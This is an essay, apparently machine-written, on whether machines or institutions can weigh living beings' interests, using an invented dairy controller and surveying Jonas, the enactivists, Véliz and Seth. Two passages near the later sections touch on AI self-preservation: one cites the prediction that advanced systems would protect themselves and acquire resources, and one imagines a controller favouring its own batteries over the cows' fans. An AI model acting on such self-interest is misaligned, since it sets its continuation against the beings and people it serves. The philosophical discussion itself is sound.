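# Can a non-living system account for the interests of living beings?

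## What would it take for a system to account for a living being's interests?

Whether a non-living system can account for the interests of living beings is a question in moral philosophy. It mainly concerns machines and organisations, such as companies and public agencies, whose decisions make lives better or worse. Some philosophers argue that a system such as a computer program can never do this properly, because it does not suffer or die and so nothing matters to it. Others reply that a system with the right information and sound rules can treat a living being well without caring about it. The debate draws on work about animals, plants and consciousness, and on machine ethics, the study of whether and how artificial systems can act ethically.

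Farm animals make a useful test, since few people doubt that they can suffer and software already manages many of them. According to *Animals and AI*, a London School of Economics research page, AI systems already shape how people monitor and treat animals, often without explicit thought for their sentience or welfare. In *The dangers of AI farming*, Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch describe a shipping container packed with live animals in which AI controls feeding and growth. The owner tips in food waste and doesn't need to know anything about the animals.

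### A controller in a barn

In a less extreme, invented case, a dairy farm installs a controller in its barn. Sensors record each cow's temperature, gait and milk yield, and every morning the software sorts the herd. Most cows stay as they are, a few go on the vet's list, and occasionally one is sent to slaughter, which farmers call culling. Nobody reviews the lists. This morning cow 412 has a slight fever, walks unevenly and gives less milk than last week. Does the controller account for her interests?

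In one sense, a system accounts for a cow's interests if it registers the facts about how she is doing. A controller that measured only milk would have no information about her limp. Even good sensors register such facts imperfectly. Roelofs and van Knegsel (2026), in *Ethical and practical trade-offs in AI- and sensor-based disease detection*, point out that a higher alarm threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed cases, and that researchers know less about how these errors affect the animals than about the sensors' technical performance. Tamminen and colleagues write in *Frontiers in Veterinary Science* that current dairy tools prioritise detecting illness over a wider view of welfare that would include natural behaviour and positive experiences.

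A system can register a fact without giving it weight in a choice. Suppose a vet visit today costs $150, while waiting would cost the farm $90 in lost milk and leave cow 412 in pain for twelve more days. A controller that counts only money will wait. If it also counts each day of pain as a $10 cost, waiting costs 90 + (12 × 10) = $210, so it calls the vet. The two options are equal at $5 per day of pain, and any higher figure favors calling the vet.

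Somebody has to choose what a system penalises and how heavily. A controller that penalises only days of pain will tend to favour slaughter for a lame cow, because a dead cow has no more painful days. If it also counts lost years of life, it may favour treatment. Werkheiser (2024), in *The shape of welfare*, argues that people sometimes disagree about farm sensors because they mean different things by "welfare", even though they agree on the facts.

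A system can also respond to a fact about an animal's welfare without giving any weight to the animal's interests. Gong, da Silva and Cabrera (2026), in *Optimizing Dairy Cow Replacement Decisions Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built something close to the barn controller, though only in simulation. Each month their program either keeps a cow or replaces her with a young one, and it learns by trial and error which choice pays, over 500,000 training runs for each set of market prices. Its reward is the income from milk and calves minus the cost of feed, breeding and treatment, or, if the cow is replaced, the slaughter price minus the cost of the replacement. The program culls cows with clinical mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, about three to four months earlier than healthy ones. But it counts mastitis only as a cost to the farm, $387 in the first three months after calving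 and $147 from the tenth month on, and does not count the cow's pain. Changing only the prices raised the average productive life of a simulated cow from 3.5 years under 2025 market conditions to between 4.2 and 4.7 years under the four other scenarios. The researchers present the work as a feasibility study and list lameness among the things it leaves out, so the program would not count cow 412's limp even as an expense.

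A further question is whether the system values the animal for her own sake. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) distinguishes what is valuable for its own sake from what is valuable because it serves something else. A farmer who values cow 412 because she is a good milker values her for what she provides. A farmer who pays the vet to treat an old cow that will never earn the money back probably values her for her own sake. The controller with its $10 price on pain behaves somewhat like the second farmer, but an engineer could change the 10 to 0, or to minus 10, and nothing in the controller would register the change as a loss. To value something is to treat it as mattering for its own sake, not only to record a number for it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much this requires beyond the right pattern of behaviour.

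Finally, accounting for interests can mean answering for the decision. A neighbour can ask the farmer why cow 412 went on the truck, reject her reasons and blame her. The controller might print a reason code, but blaming the controller would be pointless. Véliz (2021) concludes in *Moral zombies* that if AI systems are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do.

So the controller with the $10 price does the first two things but seems to do neither of the others. Conversely, a farmer may be devoted to her cows and still miss a fever that a sensor would catch. Farmers who make these decisions themselves don't always put the cow first either. *How Dairy Cows Are Culled from Freestall-Housed Dairy Herds in Wisconsin* (2026), a survey of sixty dairy farms, found that the leading reasons for culling were milk production, infertility and somatic cell count, a marker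 of udder infection. Only 6.7 per cent of the farms relied on their vet's advice in deciding to put a cow down. Yet some farmers said their emotional connection with an animal made culling hard. The controller has no such difficulty, and the question is whether that is a defect.

### Interests and who has them

An interest is something that makes a being's life go better or worse for that being, and welfare is how well that life is going for it. A being can have an interest in something without being interested in it. Bruckner (2025), in *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis*, gives the example of a deer, which has an interest in the fat it carries into winter but presumably never thinks about it. Something can also be called "good for" a thing that has no interest in it. Oil changes are good for an engine only in the sense that they keep it working for the people who use it.

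Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. It is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, which means having any experience at all. In *Robots with Moral Status?*, DeGrazia (2022) stresses the difference because a future robot might be conscious but find nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally in their own right. DeGrazia's analysis has three parts: the being has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations exist because of its interests. The third part matters because an agent can have a duty about how to treat something without owing that duty to it. A museum visitor, for example, has a duty not to slash the paintings, but owes it to the people who care about them. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. The farmer is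 both an agent and a patient. Cow 412 is a patient but, on the usual view, not an agent. The controller appears to be neither, although it determines what happens to her.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how far interests extend beyond sentient animals. Dussault (2018) describes the two sides in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*. One side includes Paul Taylor, who called every organism a "teleological center of life", meaning that all its workings aim at keeping it alive and reproducing. It also includes Gary Varner, who proposed a more exact test. An organism has a biological interest in whatever would help one of its parts do the job for which natural selection preserved that part in the organism's ancestors. A plant can therefore have an interest in water. Animal ethicists usually reply that this reasoning would give artefacts interests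 too, since people also say that things are good or bad for artefacts.

Bruckner argues that plants differ from engines because they build and maintain themselves in response to their surroundings. Bean plants that grow in wind develop thicker stems than those that grow in still air, and acacias release tannins when kudu browse on their neighbours. An engine does not maintain itself in this way. Bruckner thinks self-maintenance is enough for things to matter to a plant, whether or not it feels anything, and he accepts the odd consequence that a future car able to look after itself would have interests too. DeGrazia rejects this argument. He grants that plants have biological needs, but he argues that a thing with no experiences has no point of view from which its needs could matter, and that a plant is like a car or the moon in this respect. Dussault concedes that only sentient beings have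 welfare but argues that a plant's health may be enough for it to count morally.

The two sides are fairly close in practice, because Bruckner holds that reasons to protect unfelt interests are extremely weak, and DeGrazia says that if plants did have interests, those interests would not weigh much. The dispute makes no difference for cow 412, who is both alive and sentient. But it does bear on what a decision-maker needs, because if things can matter to a bean plant that feels nothing, then feeling is not the only possible source of mattering, and being alive becomes a serious alternative.

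### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Calling the controller "not a moral agent" may be too blunt, since machines can be involved in ethics to different degrees. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 essay by James Moor, distinguishes four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots of the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor illustrates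 this with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, the capacity to have thoughts about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

A barn controller that counts only money is an impact agent, and its effect on the cow is bad. With the $10 price on pain, it becomes an implicit agent. To be an explicit agent, it would have to work out what to do in a case for which nobody had set a price, such as a lame cow with a newborn calf. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only one of degree. This is plausible, because an engineer could keep adding prices and rules for conflicts between them. Moor thought explicit ethical robots were still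 futuristic. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, argues that machines have since barely reached that stage and that a "huge gulf" separates them from full agents.

Not everyone accepts the scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Véliz holds that explicit and full agents are a single category, because identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience. If she is right, the controller cannot become the third kind of agent, however well it is engineered, unless it can also feel.

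### The argument against leaving it to systems

The case against the controller, and against institutions that make similar decisions, has a common form:

1. To weigh a being's interests properly, a decision-maker must value that being for its own sake.
2. Only something that has X can value anything for its own sake.
3. Machines and institutions lack X.
4. So machines and institutions cannot properly weigh the interests of living beings.
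5. People should not leave decisions that turn on those interests to a decision-maker that cannot weigh them properly.
6. So people should not leave such decisions to machines or institutions.

Step 5 is easy to leave out, but without it the argument stops at step 4. It is also open to attack. Moor suggests that a robotic decision-maker might be the wiser choice where people are too biased or incompetent to be fair, as in the relief effort after Hurricane Katrina. A decision-maker that weighs interests poorly may therefore still be the best one available. Moor also recognises that competence alone doesn't justify letting a machine decide. A robot might choose a woman's next meal perfectly well, and she could still rightly prefer to choose it herself. Someone could therefore reject step 4 and keep the conclusion on other grounds.

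Moor's reply to the worry about consciousness gives a reason to doubt step 1. A chess program plays well without being aware of anything, because it has adequate information and processes it well. Similarly, on the morning in question, the controller with the $10 price and a farmer who loves her cows may both send for the vet, and cow 412 is then no worse off with the controller. Supporters of step 1 can answer that the two will act differently when something happens that the designer did not foresee, such as a kind of distress that the farmer notices but for which nobody set a price. That answer is plausible, but it makes step 1 partly an empirical claim about how systems without values behave in new cases.

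Most of the philosophical work is about X, the property a system would need to account for a living being's interests. There are three main candidates. The first is life, since the philosopher Hans Jonas tied mattering to an organism's constant need to keep itself in existence. The second is feeling, which Véliz proposes, arguing that what cannot feel cannot value. The third is having something at stake, which John Haugeland thought good judgment required and computers lacked. These properties don't always occur together. A bean plant is alive but apparently feels nothing, and DeGrazia sees no way to rule out a robot that feels but is not alive. An objection that defeats one version of the argument may therefore not apply to the other two.

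## Does anything matter only to what is alive?

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), an essay on the new science of self-regulating machines, Hans Jonas argued that things matter only to living beings. Decades later, enactive cognitive scientists, who explain minds by starting from how living bodies maintain themselves, turned his idea into conditions that a machine could meet or fail. If Jonas was right, nothing is at stake for the barn controller, and better sensors or a longer price list would not change that.

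### Jonas and the torpedo

Jonas was answering "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short paper that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published in 1943. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell could reach it. The three wanted a definition of purpose that an observer could apply from outside. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving thing reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A clock fails this test, even though its maker had a purpose in mind, because its movement isn't directed at any particular final condition. A target-seeking torpedo passes because it uses signals from the ship to keep correcting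 its course until it hits.

In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs (2022) reconstructs Jonas's objection. Suppose a human pilot steers the torpedo. The purpose of sinking the ship belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is his instrument. If a regulator connecting the sensors to the rudder replaces him, the torpedo may follow exactly the same path. But the regulator is another mechanical part that runs down like the rest, and Jonas saw no reason why the pilot's purpose should pass to it or to the torpedo as a whole, so the torpedo still serves a purpose without having one of its own.

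The pilot serves a purpose too, since his commander wants the ship sunk. But the pilot also has purposes of his own, such as doing his duty or getting home. A thing can therefore serve someone else's purpose and still have its own. Breeders produced cow 412 to give milk, but she still has an interest in water and rest. So the fact that engineers built the torpedo for a war can't by itself explain why it has no purpose of its own.

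Wiener described the nervous system as a set of circular processes, running from the nerves into the muscles and back through the senses. This gave the cyberneticists a good reply to Jonas. If a regulator has no purpose because it only corrects errors, then a brain that works by correcting errors seems to have none either. Jonas therefore had to show that the pilot differs from the regulator in more than complexity.

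His answer was that purpose requires need. He argued that a sensor coupled to a motor has a purpose only if something between the two has a concern in the outcome, and that only living things have needs and act on them, because they depend on metabolism to exist. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, quote his point that a feedback machine exists whether it is going or at rest, but for an organism "to be going is its very existence". Somebody can unplug the barn controller on Monday and plug it in again on Friday, and it will pick up where it stopped, but cow 412 would die if her metabolism stopped.

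### How enactivists made the idea precise

"Concern" is a vague word to build a theory on, and Froese and Ziemke admit that this philosophical tradition offers little direct help to someone designing a robot. To make the word more precise, they draw partly on Immanuel Kant, who wrote long before Jonas. Kant called a living thing a "natural purpose", meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces other trees, builds its own tissue, and has parts that keep one another alive. The parts of a watch also exist for the sake of the whole, but unlike the parts of a tree, they don't produce one another.

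In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of self-production in terms of systems and named it autopoiesis. Their standard example is a single cell. The chemical reactions inside the cell make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. If either fails, the other soon does too. Varela later extended the idea to other systems, including the immune system and some social systems.

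Froese and Ziemke took two requirements from this work. One is constitutive autonomy. A system has it if its processes depend on one another to keep going and together mark the system off from its surroundings. The system must also be precarious, meaning that its conditions tend to break it up and it stops existing unless it keeps remaking itself. Froese and Ziemke argue that a system without constitutive autonomy can't have an intrinsic purpose, that is, a goal of its own rather than one its designer or user has for it.

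On its own, this gives a very crude standard of good and bad, because anything that doesn't destroy the system is as good as anything else. The other requirement, adaptivity, comes from Ezequiel Di Paolo and allows for degrees. The states in which a cell can stay alive can be pictured as a region with an edge. A cell is adaptive if, when it nears the edge, it distinguishes changes that move it closer from changes that move it away, and acts to turn the first kind into the second before it crosses.

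Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cell dies when its energy reserve falls below 20 units. It now has 30 and is losing 2 a minute, so it has (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 minutes left. A cell that is merely robust carries on as before and dies unless food arrives. An adaptive cell registers the fall and responds within the five minutes, for example by moving. In Froese and Ziemke's view, this adaptivity makes it possible for a situation to be better or worse from the cell's own perspective. They present the two requirements as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to have such a perspective, and they expect more to be added.

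### A bacterium and a flat battery

Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote at length Evan Thompson's favourite example, a bacterium in water with more sugar on one side. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a direction in which its exposure to sugar increases, and then it swims forward. Sugar molecules exist whether or not any bacterium does, but they are food only in relation to a metabolism that needs them. Thompson therefore says that the bacterium's surroundings have a significance that a chemist's description would leave out.

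From the outside, a robot that drives to its charging station when its battery runs low looks like a bacterium swimming toward sugar. A robot with a good battery gauge may be better at finding its charger than a bacterium is at finding sugar. But if the robot runs out of charge halfway across the floor, it is still the same robot, and someone can carry it to the charger. A bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer maintain its membrane and disintegrates.

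Froese and Ziemke discuss another robot, imagined by two other researchers, that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. If an experimenter adds a rule that it must stay on the left half, crossing to the right counts as failure, but only the experimenter has any reason to mind. The same is true of the $10 price on cow 412's pain, because the standard by which the controller succeeds or fails comes entirely from outside it.

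The contrast is less sharp than Jonas made it, though. Clinics keep human embryos frozen for years, during which their metabolism almost stops, and many of them develop normally after thawing. An enactivist could say that the freezer temporarily keeps the embryo intact in place of its metabolism, but much the same seems true of a switched-off robot in storage.

Froese and Ziemke also concede in a footnote that the claim that meaning comes from precarious existence does not follow by logical necessity, and does not explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge the claim by how well it fits with the rest of their theory. So, in a precise sense, the bacterium has more at risk than the robot, but it is a further claim that anything matters to the bacterium. DeGrazia would presumably deny this further claim, as he does for plants.

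### Why a bacterium and not a candle flame?

Villalobos and Ward think that enactivists infer far too much from these loops. Both sides accept that what an organism senses depends on how it moves, and that how it moves depends on what it senses. This makes the process a circle, which has no beginning, end or direction. An observer can call one stretch of the loop the environment and say that the rest aims at it, but nothing in the loop itself singles out that stretch. So the circular organisation can't be what makes the bacterium aim at sugar.

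Villalobos and Ward also deny that living things are special in responding to some parts of their surroundings and ignoring others. A candle flame needs oxygen or another oxidising gas and is unaffected by argon. The flame and the gases around it also change each other. Nobody concludes that the flame seeks oxygen or that oxygen is valuable to it. Enactivists may answer that purpose requires both the circle and the selective response. Villalobos and Ward reply that neither is enough alone, so someone has to explain why the two together would be.

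Maturana, the co-inventor of the concept of autopoiesis, thought every physical system determined its own behaviour, and he used machines to illustrate this. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers what happens next, but what happens depends on how the recorder works inside. So we can't distinguish organisms from machines by saying that organisms determine their own behaviour while machines obey instructions.

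The flame is a good objection to Thompson's version of the argument, but a weaker one to Di Paolo's, which also requires adaptivity. Villalobos and Ward mention adaptivity and set it aside. A flame that is running short of oxygen shrinks and goes out. It does not detect that it is shrinking and move to where there is more oxygen. The two requirements also fit together fairly naturally, because self-production gives a system something to lose and adaptivity makes its behaviour depend on whether it is about to lose it.

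Sachs also tells the two apart using what he calls the organisational approach, which comes from recent theoretical biology. It looks at constraints, the structures that channel a flow of energy or matter, as a membrane does. In an organism, each constraint depends on at least one other and helps maintain at least one other, and the whole set uses outside energy to sustain itself. A flame is partly like this, because its heat melts the wax that then climbs the wick and burns, but it produces neither the wick nor the wax. A cell repairs its own membrane and takes in its own supplies, so it maintains some of the conditions it depends on.

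The organisational approach holds that a history of selection can't give a thing purposes, because natural selection only works on organisms that already keep themselves alive. That conflicts with Varner's test from the debate about plants. If selection were enough, the dairy program that Gong and colleagues trained might count as having purposes, since training favoured the choices that worked. The organisational approach denies that the program has purposes, because it does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on.

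Sachs concludes that Jonas was right about torpedoes and wrong to think that science could never explain natural purpose. But he admits in one note that it isn't entirely clear why adding more constraints should make a self-organising system self-determining, and in another that his solution may describe the kind of causal loop on which purpose rests without explaining how purpose arises from it. Such an explanation is close to what Villalobos and Ward were asking for. The biologists have found a real physical difference between bacteria and flames, but they have not yet shown that sugar matters to the bacterium.

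In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the biologist Michael Levin and the roboticist Josh Bongard argue that the division between organisms and machines depends on an outdated picture of what a machine is. They had already helped to build "xenobots", tiny moving structures made of frog cells, in shapes designed by a computer program. A xenobot is a machine on some definitions but is made of living cells, which is awkward for anyone who says that no machine could have what organisms have. It is less awkward for Jonas, who could agree that a xenobot metabolises and has needs. The controller in the barn has no living cells, so the xenobot example doesn't show that it has needs too.

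### From one's own good to another's

Suppose sugar does matter to the bacterium. It still takes in sugar that its neighbour could have used, without weighing the neighbour's need against its own. So having a good of its own is not enough for a being to take account of another's. Life is therefore at most a necessary condition for valuing others, and even that claim needs an argument.

Froese and Ziemke argue that only a system that generates its own identity can genuinely own its goals. If valuing cow 412 for her own sake means having her welfare as a goal of one's own, only such a system could do it. The weight that any other system gave her pain would belong to its engineer, much as the torpedo's target belongs to the commander.

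This argument is weaker than it looks, because self-production explains some goals better than others. On the enactive account, events are good or bad for an organism according to how they affect its continued existence. This accounts well for hunger and the avoidance of danger, but valuing another being for its own sake is the case it explains least well. For example, a farmer who has the vet treat her unprofitable old cow loses money and isn't keeping herself alive by doing it.

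In *The Problem of Meaning*, the enactivists Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) say that people care about many things besides their biological needs. They develop the idea of "sensorimotor autonomy", in which stable patterns of behaviour sustain themselves and become a source of norms, much as metabolism is. A farmer who has checked her herd at five every morning for thirty years might have such a pattern. They take up this idea because a robot could have self-sustaining patterns of behaviour without a metabolism. If such patterns are enough to give an agent goals of its own, the agent doesn't need to be alive in the ordinary biological sense to have them. If they are not enough, the farmer's concern for the old cow still needs an explanation.

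Another argument, from Jonas himself, is that "life can only be known by life". An observer who knew all the laws of physics and nothing else would, he argued, see atoms passing through a region of space and have no reason to pick out an organism there. People can pick one out, Jonas said, because they are living bodies and know from inside what it is to be one. One could extend this to the barn, where a controller might have complete data about cow 412 and still miss that there is someone there with needs.

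Sachs objects that this makes purpose in nature depend on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. He reports a harsher criticism from Villalobos and Ward, who call Jonas's method an antiscientific anthropomorphism because it begins with what people know of themselves and applies it to all of life. Sachs recommends that enactivists use the organisational approach in their science, though he leaves open whether Jonas's method has a place in a broader philosophy of nature. If the organisational approach works, it also undermines the argument about recognition. It describes the difference between an organism and a heap of molecules in terms of energy flows and constraints, which a non-living system could in principle detect. People may well have learned what need is from their own case, but they can pass the knowledge on. A vet, for example, can treat a fish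 for lack of oxygen even though people don't breathe through gills.

Neither argument makes it seem that a system must be alive to weigh another's interests. The argument about ownership is better because it explains what seems wrong with an assigned value that anyone can change. But it needs a link between staying alive and caring about others, which nobody has yet supplied.

### Machines with needs of their own

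If the missing property is need, engineers might try to build it in. Kiverstein and colleagues say it has proved difficult to design an artificial agent that physically produces itself. Froese and Ziemke call this the "hard problem" of enactive AI. A designer who assembles an agent part by part gives it its identity from outside. The same is true of a designer who uses artificial evolution, because somebody must first specify what will evolve. The designer would have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself.

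In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that regulate their own internal condition, as bodies regulate temperature and blood sugar. Such a robot would have soft, easily damaged parts full of sensors, and its overriding goal would be to keep itself in working order. Man and Damasio suggest that it might then have something like feelings, through which it would sense how well it was doing and have a reason to care about what it did. The paper sets out a research programme and does not report on a finished robot.

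By Froese and Ziemke's standards, this robot would probably be adaptive but not autonomous. It could be damaged, but so could a car, and it would still be the same robot if it were torn and left on a shelf. They also point out that ordinary homeostasis protects only chosen variables and leaves the mechanism that protects them exposed. A cell maintains its whole organisation, including the parts that carry out the maintenance.

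A more mathematical approach uses a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will sense later. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about its next sensor state:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the agent's present state, A its action, S′ what it senses afterwards, and the maximum is over all the probabilities it could assign to its actions. If the results of actions are certain, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot in the middle of a room that can stay put or move one step in any of four directions has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a corner, it has three possible outcomes and about 1.6 bits. With a flat battery, it has only one, and log₂ 1 = 0. So a robot that maximises empowerment will keep itself charged even without a rule about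 batteries. Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), propose empowerment as the intrinsic value function that enactive AI needs, provided that the agent's existence is really precarious. This condition matters because a program can calculate empowerment even when its own existence is not at risk.

Simulations have the same limitation. Kiverstein and colleagues describe one in which an artificial bacterium learned to move along a chemical gradient by choosing actions that kept its expected future states close to the ones it needed. This is a fair model of adaptivity, but the bacterium has no real membrane that would dissolve if somebody closed the program. Enactivists disagree about whether a computer model of a self-producing system could ever be self-producing itself.

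All of these designs aim at an agent that looks after itself. Suppose one succeeds, and the barn controller comes to need electricity as cow 412 needs water. On a hot afternoon, the fans that cool the cows and the controller's own batteries draw on the same limited supply. Unlike the old controller, the new one has a stake in how that supply is used and a reason to favor its batteries over the fans. Its interests now conflict with those of the cows.

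Man and Damasio see the danger, and suggest that a robot with feelings should also have empathy, so that the feelings of others affect its own. That might produce concern for the cow. But the concern would then come from the added empathy, and a designer would have to decide whose feelings affect the robot and how strongly. The robot's own needs might still be useful, since without any it could not register another's trouble as bad. Much the same is true of empowerment. Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that a robot should protect the empowerment of the people around it as well as its own. If the idea were extended to cows, the robot's controller would treat lameness as bad because it limits where a cow can go, but would miss a pain that left her movements unchanged.

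A machine with its own purposes would not necessarily treat animals well. In Froese and Ziemke's strict version, the machine's goals are its own because no designer put them there. A designer therefore couldn't make the cow's welfare one of those goals, and could only set up the conditions and hope that concern for cows would emerge. Evolution did produce animals that care for their young and people who care for cows, but it also produced parasites, which are just as alive and have just as much at stake.

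### Does consciousness depend on being alive?

Life might also be necessary indirectly, because only living things can be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is currently the best-known advocate of this position, called biological naturalism. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that people's biases make them too ready to see consciousness in AI, and that they should not assume that carrying out the right computations is enough for it. He proposes that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

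Seth's view has found an audience outside neuroscience. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reports that Seth won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for a popular version of the argument. Gardels's title is stronger than the claim in Seth's scientific article. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, which calls his case probably the most developed one for the view, reports that Seth allows that an AI could be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive".

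The main difficulty has been specifying the relevant sense. Seth relies on predictive processing, the theory that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions, and on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how organisms keep themselves in the states they need to be in. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks that adopting this framework, in the ambitious form Seth gives it, was probably a mistake. Kiverstein and colleagues, who support the free energy principle, point out that it applies equally well to swinging pendulums and to the governor on a steam engine. They regard this generality as an advantage, and distinguish pendulums from systems that actively change their relation to their surroundings. But a principle that covers pendulums can't by itself explain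 why consciousness would need life.

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner calls biological naturalism indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them, then consciousness would depend on those properties rather than on life itself, and living systems would only be where they have occurred together so far. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, goes further. It cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the unexpected abilities of very simple systems, and concludes that convincing limits on what could be conscious are very unlikely.

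The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalism and finds neither entirely compelling. One holds that computers of a familiar design can't reach some type or degree of sophistication that consciousness requires, perhaps because they have no metabolism. This is a claim about what machines will be unable to do, so it becomes harder to defend as machines do more. A biological naturalist can avoid that risk by saying that a machine might match an animal's abilities and still lack consciousness, but must then explain why consciousness would depend on living material if that material makes no difference to what the animal can do.

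Seth's argument supports the case against the controller better than Jonas's does, because it connects life with experience, and it is easier to see why taking another's pain seriously might require experience than why it would require metabolism. But the case also needs the premise that a decision-maker can't weigh pain without being able to feel it. Someone who rejects that premise can accept everything Seth says about consciousness and still leave the controller in charge of the barn.

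## Must a decision-maker be able to feel in order to weigh suffering?

Véliz gives the fullest defence of the idea that only something able to feel pain can take it seriously. The "moral zombies" of her title come from a thought experiment about consciousness, in which a zombie is a physical copy of a human that behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, stands up for the weak, insults people and betrays them, all without feeling guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz grants that it could do harm, as a hurricane can, but denies that it could be a moral agent. Here she disagrees with Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had defended a "mind-less morality". She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail without feeling anything.

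### Véliz's argument

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without some experience of pain.
2. Whatever cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. Whatever values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must understand what it does to others and be able to act for moral reasons.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

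Véliz supports this conclusion with two arguments, one about understanding and one about valuing. In the first, a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason she gave. In the second, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy groceries. Véliz says the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no wish to relieve them and is only following an instruction. On this view, the values of an AI that feels nothing would be items on a list with numbers attached, like the $10 price on cow 412's pain.

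For step 1, Véliz thinks a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. A woman who has never given birth can still feel for one in labour, and the farmer doesn't need to have been lame herself. Véliz admits she can't prove step 5, just as she can't prove that rocks feel nothing, but she suspects, as Seth does, that feeling may need a biological body. If a machine did come to feel, her argument would no longer rule it out.

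Véliz's conclusion is about moral agency, but the question here is whether the barn's controller can weigh a cow's suffering properly. She allows that a robot might behave just as ethics requires without being a moral agent. To show that the controller can't weigh suffering properly, she would need a reason to think that an unfeeling system will also decide badly.

One objection is that anything that acts like a moral agent in every respect is one. Véliz doubts that a machine will ever do this, because she thinks no set of rules can capture morality. A programmer could tell a machine never to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. But vaccinations make children cry, so the programmer has to add an exception. However many exceptions the programmer adds, the machine will still go wrong in a case nobody thought of. Véliz's second reply, which she considers more important,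 is that blaming machines would let the people who built them escape responsibility. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about what a machine can do.

Véliz makes two claims. The first is that feeling is necessary for weighing suffering at all. The second is that feeling makes the weighing more accurate, so a system without it will make mistakes that a feeling person would avoid. Someone could accept the second claim and reject the first.

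### Does wanting have to feel like anything?

Véliz calls her view of motivation Humean, after David Hume, who argued that a belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. On this view, the farmer's belief that cow 412 is in pain won't move her to help unless she also has some passion, such as a wish for the pain to stop. Véliz concludes that moral reasons would not motivate an algorithm without feelings.

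One might answer that AI systems will have drives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that advanced systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. Véliz replies that "drive" is only a figure of speech here, because the system doesn't feel its drives as a person does.

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of the four capacities she considers necessary for moral agency requires phenomenal consciousness. These capacities are intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. If she is right, none of them requires sentience either. Some philosophers already count companies as moral agents that lack feelings, but Semler does not rely on that example because companies are made up of people who do feel.

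On the standard view, intentional action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who believes that Switzerland is a country doesn't usually feel anything in believing it, though she uses the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich. Desires are a harder case because wanting something often does involve a feeling. But Semler points out that the Humean account, which is popular today, defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may feel nothing in particular about the marker.

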